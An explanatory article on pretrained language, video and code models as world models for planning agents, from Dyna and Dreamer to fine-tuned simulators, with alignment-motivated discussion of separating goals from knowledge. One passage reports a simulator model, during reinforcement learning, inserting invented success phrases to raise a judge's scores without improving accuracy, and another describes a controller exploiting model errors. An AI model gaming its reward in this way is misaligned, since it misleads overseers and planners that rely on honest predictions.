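# Pretrained generative models as world models for planning agents

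## What world models and planners are, and why alignment researchers care

In artificial intelligence, a world model predicts how an environment will change, given its current state and an action. A planner compares the predicted results of the available actions and picks the action with the best one. Researchers call an agent that combines the two a model-based agent. For most of the field's history, such agents learned their world models from their own trial and error, usually in a game or with a simulated robot. Researchers now also build these agents around large generative models. These models have already learned from huge collections of text or video to continue a passage or a clip, so they contain a good deal of information about what tends to follow what.

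Using pretrained generative models as world models matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Some alignment researchers study agents whose goal, knowledge and decision procedure are separate components, which engineers can inspect and change one at a time. A pretrained language or video model learned to imitate data and isn't divided into these components. Researchers don't yet know whether methods designed for model-based agents still work when a planner uses such a model.

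### A trip to the station

Suppose someone at home has to catch a train in 30 minutes. The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, such as the person's location and the time left. The actions are the available choices, which here are walking to the station or going to the bus stop and waiting. The transition model is the part of a world model that maps a state and an action to the next state, or to a distribution over next states if chance is involved. Here, walking always takes 25 minutes, while the bus takes 10 but doesn't come one morning in four. The reward is a number that scores what happens. Catching the train adds 10 points and a long walk subtracts 2.

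A planner can now compare the options. Walking is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points and waiting for the bus 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so walking wins. Looking one step further turns up something better. The bus stop lies three minutes along the road to the station and has a display, so the person can go there, read it, ride if a bus is coming and walk on if not. That plan is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5. To find it, the planner needs a rollout, which is a sequence of predicted states, each computed from the one before, and a horizon (the number of steps in the rollout) of two instead of one. The general rule behind the arithmetic gives each state $s$ a value $V(s)$, the best total reward obtainable from there:

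$$V(s)=\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\,r+V(s')\,\big]$$

Here $T$ is the transition model, $s'$ is the next state and $r$ is the reward for the step. Being at the stop has value 10 if a bus is on its way and 8 if not. Setting out has value 9.5, the average of the two weighted by their probabilities. An agent that plans several steps, carries out the first, observes the result and plans again is using model predictive control (MPC).

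If the traveller has a heavy suitcase and the walk subtracts 6 points, the score for walking all the way drops to 4, below the score for waiting for the bus. The suitcase changes only the reward, while an improvement in the bus service would require correcting only the transition model.

Outside this narrow definition, people use the term "world model" loosely. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), writes the model as a distribution $p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, which adds the agent's next observation $o_{t+1}$ and the reward $r_t$ to the predicted state. The survey also records a broader usage that covers almost any general-purpose simulator. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. Its most useful point for planning is that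 a video generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be a poor guide to action if it loses track of hidden facts or of what an intervention would change. The action is therefore an essential part of the definition, because a model that only continues a clip gives a planner no information about its options.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, turned a similar idea into a learning program. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a loop in which the agent takes a real step and uses the outcome to update its world model, along with an evaluation function that estimates how good each state is and a policy that maps each state to an action. It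 then updates the evaluation function and the policy again using hypothetical steps drawn from the world model. Sutton tested this in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid with a reward only at the exit. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, the system had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. Without them it learned far more slowly, because each early trip taught it only one more step of the route, counting back from the exit.

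Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the approach to video games that the agent sees as raw pixels. Their agent has three networks. One compresses each frame into a short list of numbers, a second predicts the next list from the current one and the action, and a third, the controller, chooses the action. For a car-racing game, the first two networks had about 4.8 million parameters in total and the controller had 867. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the first two on 10,000 episodes of random driving without the reward, which they used only to train the controller. The finished agent averaged 906 points, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. In a second experiment, based on the shooting game Doom, they trained the controller entirely inside the learned model and then moved it to the real game, where it dodged fireballs for about 1,100 time steps, above the required 750.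 The design descends from an architecture that Schmidhuber published in 1990, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, and what was new was the deep-learning tools.

Those car-racing and Doom controllers did not look ahead when they acted, but DeepMind's MuZero does. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combined a learned model with a tree search and matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi. MuZero had to learn a substitute for the rules of each game, which AlphaZero had been given. MuZero's model predicts only the reward, the value of the position and the policy, not the board or the screen.

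The Dreamer programs went back to training a policy inside the model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. It rolls its world model forward 16 steps at a time, trains its policy on those imagined sequences, and then acts without lookahead. Using the same settings for every task, it beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples.

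### Predictors that learn from other people's data

All of these agents gathered their experience in the environment where they would later act, so each observation came with a record of the action that preceded it. Most could also correct their models, because a wrong prediction led to a worse result than expected, which went into the next round of training. But correction was not guaranteed. When Sutton blocked a path that his agents had learned, one version of Dyna found the detour after about 800 steps, while another kept receiving almost no reward.

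Dreamer 4 moves away from this arrangement. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on a fixed dataset of recorded Minecraft play and never let it practise in the game. It still obtained diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its world model learned mostly from video with no record of the players' actions, and needed only a small amount of footage labelled with actions to learn what the controls do.

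Models pretrained on the internet's text or video go further in the same direction, and their appeal is the breadth of their training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the diversity of training data limits how well any system can generalise to the physical world, and that only the open internet offers enough diversity, since no foreseeable fleet of robots could record as much. The drawback is that other people chose the actions in that data, for reasons the data often leaves out, and most video has no action labels at all. Pretraining scores the model on how well it continues the recorded data, not on how well it predicts what would happen if an agent intervened and acted differently. The model also doesn't learn from the agent's own failures unless engineers arrange further training. The paper acknowledges that the events that matter most for safety, such as rare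 faults, may be missing entirely from a static dataset.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge borrowed a pair of terms from statistics that separate what a planner does from what a trained network does. Direct optimisation means searching for the best answer to the case at hand at the moment of decision. If $J(s,a)$ is the total reward that the world model predicts after action $a$ in state $s$, the agent computes

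$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_{a} J(s,a)$$

and starts afresh in every new state. Amortised optimisation means training a function on many solved cases so that it later outputs an answer without searching. Given a dataset $D$ of states paired with good actions, training looks for the parameters $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$ that best reproduce those actions:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^*)\sim D}\big[L\big(a^*, f_\phi(s)\big)\big]$$

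$L$ measures the mismatch between the recorded action and the function's output. Once training ends, the agent only needs to evaluate $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. (Millidge's original formulas are for statistical inference; the ones here are the equivalents for choosing an action.) The first formula optimises over actions, which the agent can only do once it faces the decision. The second optimises over parameters beforehand, which spreads the computation used in training over all later decisions. For example, a traveller who works out a route from the timetable is optimising directly, while a commuter who walks to the bus stop out of habit is using an amortised answer.

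A chess program that searches needs the rules and a lot of computing time, and its choice converges on the best move as that time increases. A program that has learned to map positions to moves needs millions of games to learn from, but then answers almost at once. Extra computing power only helps it fit its dataset more closely, so if the dataset holds the games of club players, even a perfect fit plays like a club player. This limit is higher when the training examples come from a search, because the program then imitates stronger play than any archive of human games contains.

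MuZero combines a learned policy with planning. The policy proposes moves, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) tries them out in a learned model, growing a tree of possible futures and spending more effort on promising branches. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The agent chooses among moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, and training adjusts the policy to match those proportions. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Go, the trained program still benefited from more search at ten seconds a move, about a hundred times its search time during training, and performed as well as a search that used the true rules. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which they suggest may be because the model was less accurate there. The program also played Atari well with a single simulation,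 which amounts to following the policy alone. They infer that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search.

An agent can have a world model without being a direct optimiser. Dreamer is an example, since its policy has done all its learning before it acts. Like Dreamer's policy, a pretrained language model is amortised, because it maps a passage to probabilities for the next word in one pass. Adding a planner to the language model combines direct optimisation with a predictor that learned by fitting a dataset.

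### Keeping the goal apart from the knowledge

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that meet set constraints instead of maximising a score, argues in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* for keeping the world model in a separate module from the decision algorithm. Its working hypothesis is that engineers must write the decision algorithm by hand, so that people know its principles in advance and can verify, or ideally prove, its properties. This excludes a single large network that turns observations directly into actions, because its decision rule emerges from training.

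The station example shows the benefits of keeping the goal, knowledge and plan separate. The goal is in the reward, so changing it means editing a number. The knowledge is in the transition model, which anyone can check against actual bus departures without considering the goal. The plan exists as a series of predicted states before the person leaves the house, so somebody else could read it and object. If a network doesn't explicitly separate these parts, researchers would have to find them inside it. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes using interpretability tools (methods for reading a network's internals) to locate the network's concept of the desired goal and its internal search process, then directing the search toward that goal. This would require very good tools and a network that contains a search process. An agent with an explicit planner lets researchers set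 the search's goal directly.

Separating the world model from the planner does not by itself make the model's predictions readable or keep them independent of the task. MuZero has an explicit planner, but its designers did not constrain what its internal states mean, so a record of its search would be lists of numbers that no one can interpret. Dreamer's model can turn its predicted states back into images. Text and video models have the advantage of producing readable predictions to begin with. Dynamics and policy can also be kept separate within one network by restricting its internal connections. In Dreamer 4, a single network holds the policy, the reward predictor and the dynamics, but Hafner and colleagues blocked the path from the task description to the predictions, so the task can affect a predicted future only through the actions. They call this restriction crucial. Without it, the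 predicted future could change with the task even when the actions stayed the same.

SatisfIA assumes that the agent already has a sufficiently good world model, so that the project can study the decision algorithm first. A large pretrained model is the obvious candidate, but the main doubt about the approach is whether a planner can rely on the model's predictions. Such a model learned to match recorded data, and its predictions are most trustworthy in situations that the data covers well. A planner compares many actions, including some that nobody in the data ever took, and selects the one with the highest predicted result, even if that prediction is high only because it is wrong. Millidge argued that direct and amortised optimisers need different approaches to alignment, a claim that other researchers dispute. The problem of choosing actions because a model wrongly predicts good results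 is older than pretrained models. In one of Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiments, a controller survived for an average of 2,086 out of 2,100 time steps inside the learned model but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 that random play achieved.

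## Building a transition model from a language or video model

A planner must predict what would follow each action it considers, and engineers have five main ways to get these predictions from a pretrained model. They can prompt a language model for the next state, fine-tune it on recorded transitions, have it write a program that simulates the environment, make a video generator respond to actions, or train a small predictor on a video model's internal features. The choice largely determines how much data they must collect and how many possible futures the planner can examine within its compute budget.

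### Asking a language model what happens next

The simplest method involves no training. Engineers describe the environment in a prompt, add the history so far and the proposed action, and ask a language model to write what comes next, as the planners RAP and WebDreamer do. The model computes

$$\hat{o}_{t+1}=f_\theta(c,\;o_{\le t},\;a_{\le t})$$

where $c$ is the description, and $o_{\le t}$ and $a_{\le t}$ are the observations and actions up to now. The result is an observation, such as the text that a terminal prints, and not the full state. The files on the computer's disk also belong to the state, and the model has to infer them from the earlier commands in its prompt.

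In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, the prompt for a Linux terminal describes the task, permitted keystrokes, installed software and free disk space, and includes example commands with their output. It can also dictate part of the outcome. One sample specifies that a large download finishes and the installation then fails because the disk is full. This is useful for building practice environments, but it also means that a planner's predictions can depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the action.

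All the knowledge in this method comes from pretraining, and the results vary widely. *WebWorld* (Xiao, Tu et al., 2026) tested how well several models could predict the way a web page would change after an action, with another language model grading the predictions against the real page. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 71.3 out of 100, GPT-4o 59.5 and the small open model Qwen3-8B 26.9, although the paper attributes the open models' low scores to badly formatted answers. Predicting what a machine-learning program will print is harder. In *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang et al., 2026), the better of two large models matched the real output for 41.1% of programs.

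Each prediction requires a full call to the model, and the number of calls grows quickly with search depth. An exhaustive search three steps deep, with five actions available at each step, needs 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 predictions. The prompts are also long because they include the whole history. In the Qwen team's data, prompts often run to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments), while the predicted observation usually takes a few hundred to a few thousand.

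### Fine-tuning on recorded transitions

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on records of what actually happened. For WebWorld, a simulator of web pages, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid I,h_t)$$

where $\tau$ is a recorded session from the dataset $D$, $I$ is the instruction, and $h_t$ is the history of pages and actions up to and including the current action. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the page that really came next. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss on all sorts of text, so the model already knows what web pages look like. Fine-tuning teaches it which page follows which click.

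Xiao and colleagues represent each page mainly as a text outline of its buttons, links and fields. Their training data include 293,000 sessions from crawlers clicking at random, 38,000 from language-model agents exploring sites with their own goals, and 94,000 from agents carrying out assigned tasks. Reformatted copies and other material brought the total to 1.06 million. A final round of training used 1,000 examples in which the model reasons about what will change before predicting the resulting page. The 8-billion-parameter version then scored 70.1 on the test where Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, had scored 26.9. Learning the expected format must account for some of that gain.

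A model can only learn about failure if its data contains failures. For the assigned tasks, Xiao and colleagues kept only the successful sessions, and they report that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. They don't say what causes the optimism, and these sessions make up less than a tenth of the data, but keeping only successes favors optimistic predictions. So does a second filter, which drops every step where the page did not change. It removes pages that loaded too slowly, but it also removes clicks on buttons that really do nothing. The Qwen team uses a similar filter so that its model doesn't learn to copy the previous screen.

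MLE-World, by contrast, keeps failed runs in its training data. It serves agents that write machine-learning programs, which normally have to train a model to test an idea. Given a program, the list of installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit, it predicts the type of error, if any, the terminal output, the validation score and whether the program will produce a file to submit. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 logged runs, of which 52.3% crashed and 7.0% ran out of time. They kept the failures because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the most important to recognise during a search. They also collected programs from five different agent models, citing evidence from *From Word to World* that a mixture makes a simulator more robust to the agent that later uses it.

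The fine-tuned model matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best prompted model, and used 13 to 1,061 times less GPU time than the prompted models. But the new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training data. On three tasks left out of training, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the best prompted model, so much of the advantage depends on having logs from the same task. Accuracy also depended on whether the outcome could be inferred from the input. MLE-World predicted every syntax error, since those are visible in the code, and did worst on timeouts.

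Qwen-AgentWorld applies fine-tuning on a much larger scale, using more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones. Training has three stages. The first uses the ordinary next-token loss, except that when a reply shares so many words with the action that it is nearly a copy, only 5% of its tokens count towards the loss. The full reply stays in the context for later steps. The second stage uses 7,094 examples to teach the model to reason before it predicts. The third uses reinforcement learning, with a language-model judge scoring each prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. For some of the data, a program also checks whether the answer is correct. The judge's scores have nine times the weight of these checks.

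During this last stage, the model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. To counter this, the team used the programmed checks, required exact matches where only one answer is possible, and showed the judge only the final prediction, not the reasoning. An invented success message would be especially harmful in a planner because it would make a bad action look good. Factuality improved by 11.3% during the third stage, more than any other quality, but remained the lowest-scoring of the five throughout.

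### Having the model write a simulator

A language model can also write a program that makes the predictions, and the planner then runs the program instead of calling the model. The result is a code world model. Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, give the model a written description of an environment and a small set of recorded transitions, usually from ten episodes. The model writes a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and a signal $d$ for whether the episode has ended. No network weights change. The recorded transitions act as tests, and the program's accuracy is the share of outputs it gets right:

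$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{3}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{s}'_i=s'_i]+\mathbf{1}[\hat{r}_i=r_i]+\mathbf{1}[\hat{d}_i=d_i]\Big)$$

Each $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the prediction matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. The method, GIF-MCTS, searches for a good program with Monte Carlo tree search and scores each branch by its accuracy. At each point in the tree, the language model writes new lines, improves a program using one of its wrong predictions, or fixes a program that crashes.

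With GPT-4 Turbo and ten model calls per environment, the programs reached an average accuracy of 0.91 in environments with discrete actions, but only 0.40 in those with continuous actions, many of which simulate complicated physics. Dainese and colleagues also measured how well a planner did with each program, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is planning with the true environment. The planner averaged 0.81 with discrete actions and 0.26 with continuous ones. Planning scores fell below accuracy partly because the programs often failed to recognise the end of an episode. Successful endings are rare in the recordings, and a planner can't aim for a success that the program doesn't predict. In a small game about matching weapons to monsters, a program with 0.71 accuracy gave a planning score of only 0.31. With 50 model calls, both accuracy and the planning score reached 1.

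Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, start from written rules and need no recorded transitions. Their system accepts a program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test states without breaking conditions the user has declared, such as a quantity never falling below zero. A second language model can also compare the code with the rules. A "verified" program has passed these checks but may not match the real environment. When a weak 3-billion-parameter model wrote the code, every program passed the checks, although none was right in every case.

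Much of the success depends on the written rules. With them, the synthesised program correctly answered every test question about a simulated software project. When the language model had to infer the rules from recorded transitions alone, accuracy fell to 43%, and larger models did no better. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that random play had not produced the transitions that would reveal one of the rules. Accuracy also falls as the number of interacting rules grows. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote accurate programs for four rules, but average accuracy dropped to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen.

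### Planning through code and through a language model

Schwoebel and colleagues used the software project to compare planning with different world models. The agent has 12 steps to ship features. It loses a point for each bug and half a point for each unit of technical debt, which represents hasty work that causes bugs later. The planner tries every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth inside its world model, then takes the best action in the true simulation. The code and the language model were based on the same written rules.

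| How the agent chose its actions | Search depth | Score | Planning time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead through synthesised code | 3 | 7.5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Lookahead through the true simulation | 3 | 7.5 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Simple heuristic, no world model | none | 5.0 | under 0.01 seconds |
| Random actions | none | 3.8 | not reported |
| Lookahead through a language model | 2 | 0.0 | 86 seconds |

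The agent that planned through the language model scored 0, worse than an agent acting at random. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to false predictions that steered it away from productive actions. The score is consistent with that explanation, since an agent that shipped nothing and added no bugs or debt would also get 0. But they caution that the software treated an action as having no effect whenever it couldn't read the language model's reply as a state. The score therefore combines the effects of wrong predictions and unreadable replies, and the experiment did not record how many there were of each. They argue that in either case, planning through an unverified model was worse than not planning.

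The difference in search depth also complicates the comparison. The language model was too slow to search to a depth of three, and the comparison doesn't include the code at a depth of two. In a project where today's debt causes bugs later, a shallower search could lower the score even with perfect predictions. A related test by the same team suggests that prediction errors can do this kind of damage without any formatting problem. In that test, a small neural network trained on 10,000 transitions, which outputs numbers instead of text, led the planner to a score of −2.6. The language model also had only 7 billion parameters and ran on a laptop, and it was far weaker than the best models of 2026. The result is good evidence that a poor world model can be worse than none, but it doesn't show how a stronger language model would have done.

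### Making a video generator respond to actions

Code and text suit environments that people can describe in words or symbols. Robots and video games usually present an agent with images, and here the natural starting point is a video model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, treat such a model as a probability distribution from which the planner can draw possible futures:

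$$(v_1,\dots,v_H)\;\sim\;P_\theta\big(\,\cdot\mid l,\;o,\;a_1,\dots,a_H\big)$$

Here $v_1$ to $v_H$ are the next $H$ frames, $l$ is an instruction in words, $o$ is what the agent sees now, and $a_1$ to $a_H$ are the actions it plans to take. Most large video generators are diffusion models. Training mixes noise into a recorded clip, and the loss measures the model's error in estimating how to recover the clean version. To predict, the model starts from noise and removes it over several passes. Engineers add the actions as an input so that the model learns to produce different frames for different actions.

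An "action" can mean several things, which Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) arrange from concrete to abstract in *From World Models to World Action Models*. Motor commands suit controlling a particular robot. Camera and navigation controls let a user move through a scene. Latent actions are codes that a model infers from video to explain the change between frames, so it can learn from footage with no record of the actions taken. Written instructions suit high-level plans. UniSim accepts both robot controls and instructions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can explore in real time. NVIDIA's Cosmos is a family of video models that developers adapt to particular robots and vehicles.

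Pretraining on internet video teaches a model how objects and scenes generally move, so a smaller set of labelled recordings can teach it what the controls do. Dreamer 4 divides its learning similarly, but within Minecraft alone. Its world model has 2 billion parameters, of which 400 million compress frames and 1.6 billion predict what comes next. Hafner and colleagues trained it on between 256 and 1,024 Google TPUs. For Minecraft, the model uses only the last 192 frames, so it has no direct record of anything that left the screen before then.

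One way to keep a video model from losing facts is to store them outside it. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*, describe systems in which a game engine, or a program written by an AI coding agent, tracks the state while the video model only draws it. This combines exact state tracking with realistic images. A planner that uses video also needs a way to score the frames, because they don't include rewards.

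### Predicting features instead of pixels

Drawing every pixel wastes effort if the planner only needs to know whether the cup ends up on the shelf. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a cheaper design. An encoder, which is a network that turns video into lists of numbers called features, first learns from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the features of hidden parts of each clip. Engineers then freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and train a separate predictor for robot actions. In outline, the predictor $P_\phi$ minimises the distance

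$$\big\|\,P_\phi\big(E(o_t),a_t\big)-E(o_{t+1})\,\big\|$$

between the features it predicts and those that the encoder $E$ computes from the next real frame. The full predictor also sees earlier frames and actions.

This second model, V-JEPA 2-AC, has 300 million parameters. According to the survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues, it learned from fewer than 62 hours of robot video and could plan movements for real robot arms without rewards or training for the specific task. The planner uses model predictive control and can judge an action by comparing the predicted features with those of a picture of the goal. Each predicted frame takes only one pass through a fairly small network. People can't read the predictions, because they are lists of features rather than images.

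### World action models

In all five methods, the action goes into the model and a prediction comes out. A world action model produces both. Zhang and colleagues define it as a policy that generates its actions together with a prediction of future observations. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built one called DreamZero for controlling robots. It models the next $H$ steps of video $o$ and actions $a$ jointly:

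$$\pi(o_{t:t+H},a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{0:t},c,q_t)=\pi(o_{t:t+H}\mid o_{0:t},c,q_t)\;\pi(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_{0:t+H},q_t)$$

Here $c$ is the instruction and $q_t$ describes the position of the robot's body. The first factor on the right predicts future video of the task. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the actions that would produce that video. DreamZero learns both in a single 14-billion-parameter network, starting from a pretrained video generator. It removes noise from the video and the actions together. After the robot carries out a batch of actions, the system replaces the predicted frames with real ones, which stops errors from building up.

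In tests on real robots, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on new tasks and in new surroundings as leading models that map images and instructions directly to actions. Ye and colleagues made the system 38 times faster, so that it updates its actions about seven times a second. Without the speedup, each update would take more than five seconds.

A world action model has no separate planner to compare options. For the trip to the station, it would generate a video of someone catching the train and the matching movements, without scoring the walk against the bus. It has learned what people or robots tend to do when given an instruction, which makes it an amortised optimiser. It therefore lacks the separation that SatisfIA wants between a world model and a handwritten decision algorithm. The goal enters only as an instruction that the network has learned to interpret, so engineers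 can't edit a reward or limit a search.

Zhang and colleagues describe an "imagine-then-execute" design, in which one network generates a video and another converts it into actions. A person or a monitoring program could examine the video before the robot moves. Other designs save time by passing the video model's internal features directly to the component that chooses actions, but Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the intermediate result harder to interpret and inspect.

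### What speaks for each route

| Route | Input and output | Training loss | Cost of one prediction | What pretraining contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | Text history and action in, next observation out | None | A call to a large model | All the knowledge |
| Fine-tuned language model | The same | Probability of the recorded reply, sometimes followed by a judge's score | A call, often to a smaller model | Language, code and general facts |
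| Synthesised program | Symbolic state and action in, next state out | None, but the program must pass tests | A fraction of a millisecond | The ability to turn rules into code |
| Action-conditioned video | Frames and actions in, future frames out | Error in removing noise | Several passes through a large network | How scenes and objects move |
| Predictor on a frozen encoder | Features and action in, next features out | Distance from the real next features | One pass through a small network | The features |

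Prompting is the quickest way to start and the only one of the five methods that needs neither recordings nor complete rules. It makes the most sense when the agent has few options to compare and a wrong prediction does little harm.

Fine-tuning is worth the effort when an organisation already has many logs from the environment where the agent will work. In MLE-World, predictions from the fine-tuned model helped an agent choose among four candidate programs at each step, and with the best selection rule the agent's average position on contest leaderboards rose from the 45th to the 52nd percentile. Better predictions don't always bring such a gain. When an agent used WebWorld to look one step ahead on a set of simple web tasks, its score rose from 64.3 to 65.5, or to 67.5 when the stronger GPT-5 compared the predicted pages. Xiao and colleagues conclude that WebWorld is more valuable for producing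 practice data. After training on 8,000 sessions generated with WebWorld, another model's success rate on a harder set of web tasks rose from 15.1% to 24.3%.

The case for code is strongest where people can write down the rules. In three small simulated worlds, Schwoebel and colleagues' programs predicted all 24 test rollouts of 20 steps without an error, while a language model predicting one step at a time completed none. On the software project, the code simulated about 15,000 steps a second, while the language model took about three seconds per step. Code is also the easiest kind of world model to audit, since a programmer can read a wrong rule and correct it. But this approach requires a description of the rules, and Dainese and colleagues' method assumes an environment without chance or hidden information.

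Video models apply where no one could write down the rules, as with cloth, liquids or a crowded kitchen, and people can watch their predictions. Their main drawback is the amount of computation they need to run. A predictor on a frozen encoder suits a robot that must compare many short movements and has a picture of its goal, provided that the encoder's features capture what matters for control. Even adequate features don't guarantee success. Schwoebel and colleagues tried several controllers with frozen V-JEPA 2 features, and none could swing up a pole and balance it in simulation. They attribute the failure to control, not perception.

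## Predicting the effect of an action the agent chooses

Recorded data shows what happened after people took an action, usually for their own reasons. A planner needs to predict what will happen if the agent takes the same action for a different reason. The two outcomes can differ greatly even when a model fits the data perfectly, because people often act on information that was not recorded.

A model trained to continue records learns $P(o\mid s,a)$, the probability of outcome $o$ given that state $s$ and action $a$ occurred together, but planning requires $P(o\mid s,\mathrm{do}(a))$. The "do" means that someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what would normally have led to it.

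### Asking for a refund

Suppose a software agent can request refunds on behalf of a shop's customers, 30% of whom have a valid claim. In the past, 90% of customers with a valid claim and 5% of the rest asked for a refund. The shop grants 95% of valid claims and 5% of invalid ones. The records don't show whose claim was valid.

| Per 10,000 customers | Number | Asked in the past | Refunds granted | Refunds granted if the agent asks for everyone |
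|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid claim | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,565 | 2,850 |
| No valid claim | 7,000 | 350 | 18 | 350 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,050 | 2,583 | 3,200 |

The shop granted 2,583 of 3,050 requests, so a model trained on these records predicts success about 85% of the time. An agent that makes a request for every customer succeeds only 32% of the time. The shop applies the same rules in both cases, but 89% of the people who made the past requests had a valid claim, compared with 30% of all customers.

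This error can reverse a decision. If a refund is worth 20 points and a request subtracts 8, the model's 85% estimate gives asking an expected value of 0.85 × 20 − 8 = 9 points, but asking actually loses 1.6 points on average. More records of the same kind won't correct the error, because 85% is the correct refund rate for the requests in those records.

Let $u$ stand for the facts that the records omit, here whether the claim is valid. Then

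$$P(o\mid s,a)=\sum_u P(o\mid s,a,u)\,P(u\mid s,a)$$

$$P(o\mid s,\mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_u P(o\mid s,a,u)\,P(u\mid s)$$

The formulas differ only in the last term. They agree if, once the state is known, the action gives no further information about hidden facts that affect the outcome. That would be true if customers had asked at random, or if the state included a receipt that settled whether the claim was valid. Estimating the probability also requires data in which the action was taken in that state.

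### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

The problem gets worse over several steps, because a sequence model predicts each step from a history that includes the agent's earlier actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's games, without being told where the prize was, learns that an opened box always contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

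A second example shows why experience may not correct a model that mistakes its own choices for an expert's. The expert plays the best of five slot machines 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. Suppose a model imitating this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The model should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by 0.75/0.25 = 3. But if it treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. The odds double, so the model gives machine 3 a higher probability of being the best after losing on it. In two of three sample runs, the model spent most of its 20 plays on a wrong machine. When it treated its past choices as interventions and learned only from the payouts, all three runs ended on the best machine.

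A planner's rollouts can contain the same error. Once a refund request appears in the history, the model in the earlier example raises the probability of a valid claim from 30% to 89%. Every later prediction, such as whether an appeal would succeed, is then based on that inflated probability. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ordinary text. A language model that can't reliably identify a research paper's author guesses "Maxwell" and then continues as though Maxwell were the author, because people who name an author usually know who it is.

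Large language models show a related effect. In a task that involves looking up numbers and keeping a running total, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model makes more errors when its context contains its own past errors, and that showing it fewer past turns helps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises the finding, larger models were no less prone to this effect, but letting the models reason before answering removed it. The task doesn't cleanly test self-delusion, because it has no hidden fact for the model to be wrong about.

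Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the observations already reveal the hidden facts. An agent that can read a customer's whole order history may not need to infer anything from the request. The danger is greatest when the history is short or ambiguous and the agent can't gather more information.

### Conditioning on success

Some agents skip the comparison of actions. Engineers train a model on recorded episodes labelled with their results, then ask for the action that typically precedes a good result. If $G$ means that the episode reached its goal, the model's picture of the environment becomes

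$$P(s'\mid s,a,G)=P(s'\mid s,a)\;\frac{P(G\mid s,a,s')}{P(G\mid s,a)}$$

The fraction gives extra weight to lucky next states. In the station example, the bus doesn't come one morning in four, but it came on every morning when someone waited for it and caught the train.

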